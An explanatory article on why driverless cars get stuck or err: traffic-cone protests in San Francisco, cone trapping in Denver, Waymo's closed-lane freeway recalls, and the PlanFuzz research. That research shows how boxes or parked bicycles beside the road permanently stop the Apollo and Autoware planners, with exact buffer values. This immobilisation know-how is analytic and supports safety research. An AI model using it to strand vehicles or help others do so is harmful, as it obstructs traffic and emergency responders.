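# How simple tricks and repeating loops defeat driverless cars, and what this shows about their understanding

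## How a driverless car decides to move, stop or ask for help

A robotaxi carries paying passengers with no human driver inside. Software drives it using cameras, radar, laser scanners and a detailed map, and several companies now run robotaxis in American cities. Most trips are uneventful, but some failures have become famous because they look so foolish. Protesters in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its hood, a tactic they named coning. An artist drew a ring of road markings meant to let a driverless car in but not out. Robotaxis in a parking lot honked at one another through the night, and another robotaxi drove its passenger in circles around a parking lot. Such failures may show that the cars understand little of what they see, or may only show that nobody had prepared them for the situation.

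These cases are rare compared with the amount of driving. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs many of these cars, had 4,488 of them in November 2026, judging by two recalls that appear to cover its whole fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, and the fleet adds about 4 million a week (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). The company also calculates that its cars have 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have over the same distance. That figure covers only crashes, so it leaves out most of the cases above, such as a car standing still with a cone on its hood.

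### From sensors to a path

When a robotaxi on a two-way street comes up behind a delivery van stopped in its lane, the traditional design splits the problem among modules that run one after another. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) outlines this design before turning to incidents of badly chosen stops.

Perception turns the raw sensor data into a list of objects, lanes and signs around the car. Here the list would include a stationary van, a centre line and an oncoming cyclist. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. In this case, the estimate is that the van will stay put and the cyclist will soon draw level with it. The planner uses the list and these estimates to choose the car's path and speed for the same few seconds. A control module turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking. The cycle repeats many times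 a second with new sensor data.

Perception passes on more than the names and positions of objects. One of the few public examples of its output comes from a minor accident in Phoenix in May 2024, when an empty Waymo car pulled over in an alley and hit a wooden utility pole. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which Waymo had to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, lists the conditions for such a collision. The pole stood inside the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface. It was in the car's intended path, with nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided anyway. Perception had also given it a low "damage score". Waymo did not define the term, but it probably means an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do, which the planner uses to decide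 how hard to avoid it. If so, the sensors may have detected the pole clearly, and the software still treated it as unimportant.

Errors in prediction can also lead a car to make the wrong decision. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Some of its cars then stopped for a school bus, as the law requires, but drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars have a feature that keeps them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Using the new predictions, the software wrongly classified the waiting car as blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and moved it on. The feature had existed before the update without causing this problem. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions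 to the behaviour, and changed the software so that clearing the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus.

The route planner uses the passenger's destination and a street map to choose which streets to take, then gives the planner the lanes and turns to follow. If the car misses a turn, the route planner computes a new route from the car's current position. It leaves vans and cyclists to the planner, which does not take the whole trip into account, so a car can drive each stretch of road correctly and still not reach its destination.

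Tandon and colleagues note that end-to-end designs, in which a single learned model goes from sensor data towards a driving decision, have begun to challenge the modular structure. These systems still have to do the same jobs, but an engineer may find no separate list of objects to inspect and no single line of code that holds a given rule, so it is harder to tell which job went wrong.

### Hard constraints and soft costs

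Back to the van. The planner has many candidate paths before it: wait, creep forward, swing out over the centre line. Designers can rule some of them out and put a price on the rest. A hard constraint is a rule the planner may never break, whatever the cost of obeying it. A soft cost is a penalty the planner weighs against other penalties, such as delay. In one line:

$$\tau^{*} = \arg\min_{\tau \in F} \sum_i w_i\, c_i(\tau)$$

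Here τ is a candidate path and F is the set of candidates that break no hard constraint. Each c measures something undesirable along the path, such as seconds lost or closeness to a cyclist, and each w is the weight given to that measure. The planner picks the path in F with the lowest weighted sum.

In an example with invented numbers, each second of delay carries a penalty of 1 and crossing the centre line carries a penalty of 20. If the software predicts that the van will stay for a minute, the penalty is 60 for waiting and 20 for driving round, so the car pulls out once the cyclist has passed. If the centre line is instead a hard constraint, F excludes every path round the van, and the car waits for as long as the van stays.

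In *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), the planner for an off-road research vehicle adds 5 units of cost for each second of travel and 15 for each metre left to the goal at the end of the planned path. The paper also gives a reason for preferring soft costs to hard constraints, even where safety is at stake. A hard constraint is a yes-or-no test, so it counts a breach of a centimetre the same as a breach of a metre and cannot steer the vehicle towards the smaller breach when some breach is unavoidable. A soft cost can, because it grows with the size of the breach.

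Designs for ordinary roads often mix hard and soft constraints. *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (2025) makes avoiding a collision a hard constraint and keeping a minimum time gap to the vehicle in front a soft one. When another car cuts in, the planner can accept a short gap for a moment. If the time gap were a hard constraint, the planner would have to brake abruptly, or might find no plan that met every hard constraint.

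Waymo does not publish how its software weighs one hazard against another, but some of its recall reports seem to describe problems with that weighing. On May 18, 2026, seven of its cars drove between the cones that closed off freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area and entered active construction zones. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had been "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The remedy raised the priority of construction zones and improved their recognition, but Rivers counts eleven more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company took its cars off freeways nationwide. Waymo's explanation is consistent with a planner that adds up weighted costs, but it is equally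 consistent with a learned model that ranks hazards without an explicit sum, and the filing does not show which one Waymo uses.

### Stopping and asking for help

When no candidate path is acceptable, or the software's confidence in its own readings drops too low, the car enters a minimal risk condition, which means it is stopped or pulled over. The term comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering body SAE International. Tandon and colleagues list the usual steps as slowing down, pulling over to the kerb, stopping and switching on the hazard lights. A slow or stationary car is unlikely to hit anything, so this is a sound enough response when a sensor fails or heavy weather blinds the car. But it depends on other road users being able to get round the car. In one 2023 incident in the survey, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked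 them.

A car that has stopped, or whose software has low confidence about what to do, can request help from people working remotely, who answer questions or suggest a path, usually without steering the car. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car that encounters an unusual arrangement of cones at a construction site. The car sends a question, and a person confirms which lane the cones are meant to close. That person can watch live video from the car, rewind it, and see a three-dimensional picture of what the software detects. They can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The car's software checks the suggestion against its own sensor readings and can reject it.

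Other companies describe much the same arrangement. Six of them, as well as Waymo, wrote to the US senator Edward Markey about remote assistance in February and March 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, said that a truck acts on a suggestion only if and when it can find a safe way to do so. Motional said that if a remote answer does not resolve the problem, the car remains in its minimal risk condition and the company may send someone out to it. Motional also gave rare figures on what its cars need help with. In 2022 about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles, and by 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%, which the company credits to better lane changes and avoidance manoeuvres. Tesla goes further than the others by letting its staff drive a car directly as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph.

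Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving vehicles, doubts that "assistance" is always the right word. He argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a person who supplies even one additional input may count as a driver, and that the car arguably stops being fully driverless for the few tens of seconds in which it asks for help. The dispute is partly about who is legally responsible. Either way, a stuck car's next move may depend on a person's answer as well as on its own software.

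Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 people are on duty at any one time to help 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. This is enough because a typical exchange lasts seconds and because, by Waymo's account, the car resolves most of its questions before anyone replies. The system works less well when many cars ask for help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but they stopped at junctions and in the middle of them. Koopman, who was judging from outside the company, was quoted in Fortune as saying that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, but that the company could not deal with so many robotaxis needing help at the same time.

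### Deadlock and livelock

A system can get stuck in two ways, which computer scientists call deadlock and livelock. In deadlock, nobody moves because each party is waiting for another. For example, if four drivers reach a four-way stop at the same moment and each gives way to the car on the right, they are deadlocked until one waves another through. In livelock, the system keeps acting but makes no progress, as when two people meet in a corridor and keep stepping to the same side, so neither gets past.

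A planner can break a deadlock with a penalty for delay that grows until moving has the lowest total penalty, provided that no hard constraint forbids moving. This penalty does little for the pair in the corridor, who are already moving, so one of them has to do something different from last time. A planner that plans afresh from its current readings, with no record of earlier attempts, will tend to make the same choice whenever it returns to the same position.

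### Two readings of a failure

When something trivial defeats a robotaxi, people tend to explain the failure in one of two ways. One explanation is shallow understanding, meaning that the car doesn't understand what objects, rules or situations are for. Its software may label a cone correctly but contain nothing about why people put cones on roads. The other is unhandled input, meaning only that the designers didn't plan for the situation, just as a ticket machine's designer may not have planned for a bent coin. Tandon and colleagues include both explanations, writing that the cars' fallback behaviour lacks understanding of human cues such as gestures, and that rare scenarios are poorly represented in the data used to train the cars.

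Choosing between these interpretations in a given case requires knowing what the software detected and what it computed next. Companies publish little of this. Waymo declined to include its incident-level logs, operating manuals or system limits in a letter to the senator that might become public, saying competitors would learn from them. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, withheld similar details. Recall reports are more informative, but companies file them for safety defects, so a car that only honks or goes in circles may never lead to one. The explanation then has to come from a short company statement, video, passengers' accounts and what engineers know about such software in general. Any explanation based only on that general knowledge is an inference, even if it fits the incident well.

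## Traffic cones placed on or around the car

There are many videos of coning, but the companies have offered almost no explanation of it. It caught on in San Francisco in 2023, when Waymo and Cruise, owned by General Motors, both ran cars there with nobody at the wheel. Waymo had about 100 cars on the streets at a time, and Cruise had 100 by day and 300 by night, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023), an NPR report.

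### The Week of Cone

The protesters belonged to Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group that campaigns against the dominance of cars and for cycling, walking and public transport. A fair number worked in technology. On July 13 the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, was due to vote on whether both companies could charge fares and operate throughout the city. The group named the run-up to the hearing the "Week of Cone". In a video quoted in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023), it instructed viewers to find a cone, place it gently on the car's hood and make sure the car was empty. The group complained that robotaxis block buses, emergency vehicles and everyone else. San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, had a similar complaint. Her department had logged 66 incidents since May 2022, including cars that drove over fire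 hoses.

SFist (2023) at first doubted that the trick worked, because the video's clips were only two or three seconds long. Mission Local (2023) gives better evidence. Its reporter joined four of the protesters on the night of July 8. By 10:40 p.m. they had stopped three cars, a Waymo and a Cruise in the middle of Steiner Street and another Cruise a few blocks away. On their best night that week they had stopped about ten, and they sometimes noticed they had caught the same Cruise more than once. Company staff could arrive to free a car in as little as ten minutes. The group tried to leave cars with passengers alone, but dark windows made it hard to see inside.

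KQED describes two masked protesters running into a busy street on a hill, where one of them set a cone on the hood of a driverless car. The car's side lights began to flash orange, and it stood still. The protesters expected it to stay there until someone removed the cone.

Cruise told Taylor that the pranks had little effect on its fleet, and the numbers support this. Ten cars out of roughly 400 is 2.5%, and some of them were probably moving again within 15 minutes. One of the group's posts drew some 4.6 million views, but the commission still voted 3–1 in August to let both companies expand and carry paying passengers at all hours.

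### Why the car stayed where it was

The protesters themselves, rather than the cone, may have first stopped the car, since a driverless car brakes for people who run into its path, as any driver would. But that doesn't explain why it stayed still after they had cycled away.

Neither company answered NPR's questions about this. SFist noted that both had also avoided confirming or denying that a cone could stop their cars. Waymo did tell reporters that "this understanding of how AVs [autonomous vehicles] operate" was incorrect, but it didn't say what the mistake was. It can hardly have meant that cones don't stop its cars, since Mission Local's reporter was with the group when it stopped a Waymo. Waymo may have meant that the cone hadn't disabled the car, which was only waiting in a safe state, or that people were wrong about why it stopped.

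A cone on the hood would have left most of the car's view clear, because both companies mounted their main sensors on the roof. Blocked sensors are still a popular explanation for why the cars stop. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, writes that protesters paralyse the cars by obstructing their cameras. Even a partly blocked view could have hidden something important. Suppose a roof sensor is 2 metres above the road, and the tip of the cone is 1.7 metres above the road and 1.5 metres in front of the sensor. The line of sight over the tip meets the road 10 metres ahead, and the cone hides a narrow strip of road nearer than that. Sensors lower on the body may cover part of the strip. If they don't, a small child could be standing in it, and the software would have a good reason to keep the car still.

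Mission Local offers a different explanation, that the cars treat cones as sure signs of an emergency. Tangermann also gives a version of this, in which the software treats cones as no-go zones. If so, the perception system would label the cone correctly, and the rest of the software would treat the lane beyond it as closed. That is usually right for a cone on the road, and the car can look for another lane. But a cone on the hood stays straight ahead whichever way the car turns, so every lane the car tried would look closed.

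The car may also have stopped because the cone was touching it. A driverless car's software has to ignore sensor readings from the car's own bodywork, or it would keep detecting the hood as an obstacle. A cone isn't part of that bodywork, so it would register as an object at zero distance. Every path the software considered would then begin with the car already touching something. If avoiding collisions is a hard constraint, no path would be permitted, and the car would enter its minimal risk condition. This explanation is an inference from how such software generally works, and neither company described anything like it in its statements.

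All of these explanations fit what people saw. A car in a minimal risk condition normally stops and flashes its lights, so the software had probably determined that the car should not go on, but people can't tell why from the lights. The trick worked on both Waymo and Cruise cars, which is a small clue. The companies developed their software separately, so a bug in one company's program is an unlikely cause, and some form of caution common to both designs is more likely.

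The reports from 2023 describe only cones, so a cone may work because the software recognises it, because it touches the car, because it blocks the sensors' view of the road, or through some combination of these. Testing a cardboard box of the same size would have been more informative than testing another cone. The box should also work if contact or a blocked view is the cause. If the software is recognising the cone, the box should make no difference unless the software is cautious about boxes for some other reason. A glove lying flat on the hood would then help to separate contact from a blocked view, because it touches the car and hides almost nothing.

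In public, both companies treated coning as a problem with people's behavior. Waymo called it vandalism and promised to notify the police, and Cruise warned that it would cause congestion. Neither company mentioned a software change in its statement. In practice, an employee came and lifted the cone off.

### A driver without hands

Most human drivers would also stop if there were a loose object in front of the windscreen and masked strangers beside the car. But they would then get out, put the cone on the pavement, and drive on. A robotaxi couldn't pick up the cone even if it understood perfectly what cones are for, so the trick may exploit only this physical limitation and reveal nothing about the car's understanding.

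The way the companies freed their cars supports this argument. Remote assistance staff can't lift a cone either, so somebody had to go to the car. This took at least ten minutes, while a driver could have removed the cone in a few seconds. The delay was much of the reason the cars looked stupid.

A fairer comparison is with a human driver whose doors have jammed. This driver can't get out to move the cones but still has some choices, and a car with better judgement would have them too.

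Driving off slowly and letting the cone fall is the obvious one, but it works less well than it sounds. When a car brakes harder than friction can slow the cone, the cone slides forward over a level hood by

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\mu g} - \frac{1}{a}\right)$$

where v is the car's speed before braking, a is its deceleration, μ is the coefficient of friction between cone and hood, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Take μ as 0.5 and a as 8 metres per second squared, which is close to the hardest a car can brake on a dry road. From walking pace the cone slides about 8 centimetres. To slide a full metre and drop off the front, the car would first have to reach about 18 km/h (11 mph), with part of the road hidden and the protesters possibly still nearby. The cone would then be lying in front of the wheels. A sloping hood would make it easier, but this is not something a careful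 driver would try in a busy street.

Creeping to the kerb with the cone still in place is more sensible. It would clear the street even though the car remained disabled, and a driver with jammed doors would probably do it once the protesters had gone. The cars on Steiner Street stayed in the middle of the road, which is the best evidence in the episode for shallow understanding. A driver who knew that the object was only a cone, and that nobody had closed the road, would see little danger in moving a few metres.

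Yet a rule against moving with anything on the hood makes sense, because the object might be a person. Starting a manoeuvre just after contact with something the software has not identified is dangerous. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. To prevent this, a designer may accept that a cone will sometimes leave a car stuck in the road. Ziwen Wan, who studied open-source driving software at the University of California, Irvine, told NPR that developers can make such cars as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be so serious. If the companies had a rule like this, the car stopped because they had chosen that behaviour, not because of a misunderstanding or an oversight, although their choice also delayed the drivers and bus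 passengers stuck behind it.

The software or a remote employee could also use an outside loudspeaker to ask a passer-by to take the cone off, which would often be quicker than sending a van. On most streets somebody would probably do it, but it might not have worked on July 8, when one cyclist called out "Good job!" to the protesters and an older pedestrian told them the coning was wonderful.

A car with better judgement could also consider how the cone got there. Its cameras may well have recorded a person running up and putting the cone on the hood. Software that used this footage could conclude that the cone had nothing to do with roadworks. That would help if the car had stopped because it mistook the cone for a road closure, but it would not restore a blocked view or remove the cone. How much understanding would have helped therefore depends on why the car stopped.

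### Blocking cars and cones in Denver

Cones were again used to trap driverless cars in the autumn of 2026. Waymo began carrying passengers in Denver that September, and by late November it had counted at least 30 episodes in which someone trapped its vehicles and threw eggs at them. Police and the company believe one man was responsible. A company investigator had reported seven of the attacks to the police. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) reproduces a press account of the police report, which says the man stopped his own car in front of a Waymo, then took cones from his trunk and placed them around it "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving".

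The Denver district attorney's office declined to bring charges. According to Stumpf, its spokesman said that without damage there had probably been no crime. Waymo disagreed, since it had taken the vehicles out of service and spent about $2,000 cleaning them. The prosecutors kept collecting evidence and, according to Tangermann, planned to work with the City Attorney on a legal way to make the man stop. SFist had reported a similar doubt in 2023 about whether putting a cone on a hood could count as vandalism, because it breaks nothing.

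The Denver attacks are weaker evidence about cones than the headlines suggest. The Corolla stopped in front before any cones were placed, and any driver stops behind a stopped car. On a narrow street with traffic behind, that alone may be enough to hold a vehicle long enough for someone to throw a few eggs. In some incidents the man threw the eggs from the driver's seat, so he may never have got out to place cones, though he could also have placed them and sat down again.

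The cones probably stopped the robotaxi from reversing a little and pulling out around the Corolla. A human driver could drive over a plastic cone, which does little harm to a car at walking pace. A robotaxi might not do so, either because its software treats the cones as marking a closed area or because it avoids hitting any solid object of that size. The police account fits both reasons. It also makes blocked cameras a less likely cause in Denver, because cones standing on the road barely block a roof sensor's view. Contact with the vehicle can't be the cause there either, unless a cone was leaning against it.

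The argument about missing hands only partly applies. A human driver could have got out and moved the cones, but not the Corolla, and getting out to face a stranger holding a carton of eggs might not have been wise.

### Driving into lanes closed with cones

In the same autumn, Waymo's cars also made the opposite mistake, driving past cones that crews had put out to close freeway lanes. They kept doing so after two attempts to correct the problem.

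The trouble started in Phoenix, where one car on April 11 and five more on April 19 drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into planned construction zones, according to the chronology Waymo gave NHTSA for its earlier recall. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area passed between the cones. Elliot Slade, a passenger, later recalled that the Waymo "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge" (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on June 16 and started returning to the freeways on June 25. The update gave construction zones a higher priority and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also let remote staff do more for a car that had already entered one.

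Eight more incidents in closed lanes occurred between October 1 and November 6. On November 6 Waymo updated the software again to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that crews had coned off for construction. The following day, according to Rivers, another Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder of a freeway as it tried to overtake police officers who were holding back traffic.

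California's Department of Motor Vehicles justified the freeway ban that followed by calling the cars' driverless operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo withdrew nationwide on November 18. The next day it filed recall 26E086 and a companion recall about intersections where a person directs traffic. The June recall had covered 3,871 vehicles with the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system. The November recall included the sixth generation, so the newer system had the problem too.

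The public explanation of the cause is short. Wilkins quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, crediting it to the California department but linking to the federal recall report. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo told Reuters a car might enter a closed lane and continue along it in unusual circumstances. The company reported no collisions or injuries and said it was still working on a remedy. Keeping the cars off freeways prevents the error in the meantime.

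Whether the incidents were "unusual" is hard to check, because press accounts of the recall don't include the number of closed freeway lanes that the cars encountered and handled correctly. At the fleet's weekly mileage, eleven incidents in 40 days is roughly one per 2 million miles, but that figure includes city streets, where the fault could not occur. The cars may well have handled most closures correctly. Road crews would still be in danger, since a single car at freeway speed can kill someone working behind the cones.

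### Why the same object causes both errors

A car can give too much weight to one cone and too little to a whole row of them, partly because the two situations require different things from the software. The car only has to detect a single cone and keep away from it, but to respect a closed lane it has to treat separate cones as a line and infer that the empty road on the far side is off limits.

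US guidance allows crews to space cones along a closed freeway lane up to twice as many feet apart as the speed limit in mph, or 130 feet (40 metres) at 65 mph. Software that treated cones only as obstacles would have plenty of room to drive between them. A human driver knows that the lane is closed despite the gaps. Waymo's own examples of remote assistance show that its software does more than avoid individual cones, but the incidents are what one would expect when it fails to recognise that the cones together mark a closure.

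Stopping or braking hard is also more dangerous on a freeway. A car stopped on a city street with a cone on its hood is a nuisance, and the planner's calculation may include nothing that outweighs the reasons to stay still. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that on a freeway entering a coned-off lane carries a penalty of 50 and braking sharply in front of fast traffic carries 80. The planner enters the closed lane. If the designers raise the penalty for the closed lane to 100, it brakes. Waymo's June remedy sounds like a change of this sort, if its planner adds up penalties at all. But however high the penalty is, it applies only when the software has recognised that the lane is closed. That would explain how cars could keep entering closed lanes after the company had raised their priority.

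If designers make the software more cautious about every cone, the car will stop for more real road closures but will also be easier to trap with a few cones. Making it less cautious has the opposite effect. To reduce both errors, the software has to distinguish real closures from cones placed to stop the car, using cues such as whether the cones form a line, whether there are workers or machines beyond them, and whether a person has just put one on the hood.

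People do this by working out what the cones are for, usually without noticing. Hogan gives a related example in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. California police slow freeway traffic by weaving across all the lanes with their lights on, and a Waymo tried to overtake an officer who was doing this. Hogan had never heard of the manoeuvre when he first saw it after moving to the state. He was confused and had no rule to follow, but he slowed down and stayed behind because he guessed that an officer driving like that did not want to be passed.

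The two errors are therefore some evidence of shallow understanding, though not decisive, since a driver who knew why people put out cones would be unlikely to make both. Designers could write one routine for objects on the hood and another for rows of cones on freeways, and the car might then handle both situations without any general idea of what a cone is for. Hogan expects progress to come roughly this way, through one recall after another.

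The freeway incidents are nevertheless harder than the hood cones to excuse as something the designers hadn't planned for. Few engineers would have expected a masked cyclist with a cone, but cones are routinely used to close lanes. Waymo had already recalled its cars over closed lanes in June, changed how the software recognised and ranked them, and put the cars back on the freeway. The cars still mishandled some later closures. To tell whether the software lacked the concept of a closed lane or only enough examples, we would need to know how those closures differed from the ones it handled correctly, which Waymo has not explained publicly.

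## Harmless objects and pedestrians that exploit the car's caution

Researchers have made driving software stop using cardboard boxes and parked bicycles, without putting anything in its path. These objects have no set meaning on the road, unlike a traffic cone, which a car may stop for because it misreads the cone as a sign to stop.

If avoiding collisions is a hard constraint, any object that makes every moving path look unsafe will stop the car, and while it does, the car will stay stopped however heavily its planner penalizes delay.

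### Boxes and bicycles beside the road

Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, made the first systematic search for faults of this kind. Their tool, PlanFuzz, searches for ways to make a planner stop or abandon a necessary manoeuvre when nothing is in the way. They assume an attacker who can't touch the car's software or sensors and can only add ordinary things to the scene, such as boxes left at the roadside, parked bicycles, a pedestrian on the pavement or another car that obeys the traffic rules. They exclude boxes placed directly in front of the car, since the car should stop for those.

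The researchers wrote rules based on common driving norms so that the tool could separate unnecessary stops from sensible ones. For instance, a car following a lane should keep going if every stationary object is outside the lane and no person or vehicle is heading into it, so any stop under those conditions is a fault. The rules cover eight driving situations, including lane changes, junctions and parking.

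PlanFuzz then searches for an arrangement of objects that breaks a rule. Random guessing is slow because the planner outputs only "go" or "stop", which doesn't show how close a guess came. PlanFuzz therefore reads the numbers inside the program. Suppose the planner stops when the free width of the lane is less than 2.11 metres. If one arrangement of boxes leaves 2.40 metres and another leaves 2.20, the car drives on both times, but the second arrangement is closer to stopping it. The tool keeps the second arrangement, shifts or swaps a few objects, moves any that have landed on the road back off it, and tries again. Its measure of how close an arrangement comes to stopping the car also counts the program branches between the current run and the line of code that triggers a stop.

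PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a fault when it started from a scene known to lead to one. Without the distance measure, the search took about 4.5 times as long. A standard fuzzer, which feeds a program altered inputs until something goes wrong, found none of the faults in 24 hours.

The researchers tested planners from three open-source driving systems: versions 3.0 and 5.0 of Apollo, made by the Chinese company Baidu, and Autoware. They did not test the robotaxi companies' own systems, and even Baidu's robotaxis may run different code from what Baidu publishes. PlanFuzz found nine faults, and those in Apollo affected both versions.

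| Situation | Planner | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Emergency stop |
| Changing lanes | Apollo | A vehicle close behind | Gives up the lane change and may never arrive |
| Using the oncoming lane to pass a stopped vehicle | Apollo | Another vehicle or object in front of the stopped one | Permanent stop |
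| Using the oncoming lane to pass a stopped vehicle | Apollo | A box off the road | Permanent stop |
| Traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian leaving the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Stop sign | Apollo | Bicycles parked off the road | Permanent stop |

The first fault in the table comes down to one fixed number. Apollo keeps a buffer of 0.4 metres between the car and any stationary object. Narrow city lanes can be 2.7 metres wide. With a box just outside each edge of such a lane, the planner subtracts a buffer on both sides:

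$$2.7 - 2 \times 0.4 = 1.9 \text{ metres}$$

The car's software needs a gap of 2.11 metres, so it treats the lane as blocked, although the lane is empty. On a single-lane road the car then waits indefinitely, even though it could drive down the middle with about 30 centimetres to spare on each side. The boxes can also be staggered by up to 5 metres along the road.

Autoware's buffer is 1.2 metres, so the trick works on lanes up to 4.35 metres wide, which is wider than a normal motorway lane. In a simulation, the car stopped about 10 metres short of two boxes that were well clear of the road and was still there half an hour later. The researchers read the code and confirmed that the car would never move. They also drove a real car by hand along a 3.5-metre lane marked out in a parking lot, with a cardboard box and a bin beside it, and ran the recorded sensor data through Autoware. In every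 frame, the software detected both objects correctly and issued a stop command.

The stop-sign fault occurs at four-way stops, where Apollo lists the vehicles and bicycles that arrived first and waits for them to go. The list includes anything within 5 metres of the centre of a lane, which can include bicycles parked on the pavement. A parked bicycle never moves off, so the car keeps waiting. Apollo has timeouts for long waits, but two parked bicycles were enough to defeat all of them and leave the car stuck.

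PlanFuzz gave the planners the exact position, size and type of every object, so poor perception can't explain these results. The boxes exposed a badly chosen margin. The bicycles are better evidence of shallow understanding, because the software had the right label and a rule about bicycles at junctions but didn't check whether a given bicycle was waiting to cross. Even so, a simple check for a rider would probably get the car past them.

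Wan and colleagues think only one of the nine faults is an ordinary programming mistake that a patch could fix. In that one, a box off the road keeps the car from passing a stopped vehicle. The other eight come from cautious margins and rules, which the developers may already have tuned for safety. A smaller buffer would get Apollo past the boxes but also bring it closer to every real obstacle. The researchers suggest shrinking the buffer as the car slows down, because a slow car needs less room. Its size would also have to depend on the vehicle and the road, a problem they leave to later work. They also suggest detecting suspicious arrangements, such as a box on each side of a lane. That might catch an attacker, but it wouldn't help a car get between two bins that residents put out for collection.

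Commercial cars may have had similar faults. Wan and colleagues cite a passenger's video of a Waymo that got stuck for more than ten minutes near cones that weren't blocking its way. They suspect the planner because the display inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, but they had no official explanation to check this against. The car asked for remote assistance twice. They say the help made things worse, and a road crew eventually had to come.

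### A stopped vehicle partly in the lane

Autoware has changed a good deal since then, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) found that its current version, Autoware.Universe, is still easy to stop. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, they put it through 14 simulated tests of basic driving skills at the University of Michigan. They too gave the planner the true positions of everything around it.

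In one test, a stationary vehicle partly blocked the lane. The researchers tried 84 different positions and angles, running each three times. The driverless car stopped in 168 of the 252 runs and drove past in the rest. In 98% of the stops, it was between 5.64 and 8.06 metres from the vehicle. The researchers consider 1 to 3 metres a normal stopping distance, but the car never stopped that close.

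Whether the car stopped depended mainly on how far the other vehicle's centre was from the middle of the lane, and on which side. It stopped every time for vehicles up to 2.5 metres to the right, but in only 12% of runs for vehicles between 1 and 2.5 metres to the left. The car made the same choice on all three attempts at each position, so the pattern isn't random. In one position where it drove on, it passed a vehicle on its right with only about 24 centimetres to spare.

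Autoware.Universe passed this test because it hit nothing, but a car that stopped behind every badly parked van would also pass. Each run ended once a collision was no longer possible, so the results don't show how long the car would have stayed stopped.

This caution didn't make the software safe. In simulated city traffic it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At a marked crosswalk it hit no pedestrians, but in 99 of 150 runs it waited at least five seconds after the pedestrian had cleared its path or was still stopped when the run ended. When pedestrians crossed away from a crosswalk, it hit them in 78 of 99 runs. Its caution often didn't match the danger, so making it more cautious overall wouldn't help much.

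In the same simulated traffic, other cars stopped Autoware.Universe by accident. On a small roundabout, a car that edged in slightly made it plan a new path, and an error then left it stuck. The developers fixed the error after Liu and colleagues reported it. Autoware.Universe also stopped at a green light for a car on the cross street, because its prediction software did not account for that car's red light. Autoware's manual lists this as a known limitation.

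### When stopping is the wrong fallback

Tandon and colleagues argue that stopping is sometimes the wrong response to uncertainty, because it lowers the risk to the car but may shift that risk to other people. After a 2026 shooting in Austin, Texas, that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital, a driverless car stopped in the road and blocked an ambulance crew heading to the scene. Crash statistics would not include the incident, because the car hit nobody. During a storm in the same city, several driverless cars pulled over, as their makers intended in bad weather, but some partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp, and police had to intervene.

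They propose letting people at the scene influence what the car does next, and having the car choose a stopping place that leaves lanes and ramps clear. It is hard to say how often this would help, because they collected their cases from news reports and public hearings, describe them as a small sample, and have no count of the stops that prevented a crash. One of their cases also supports stopping, since the pedestrian whom a Cruise car dragged in 2023 would have been better off if the car had stayed still after the impact. Their argument supports choosing better places to stop more strongly than it supports stopping less.

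### Crossing the road as a game of chicken

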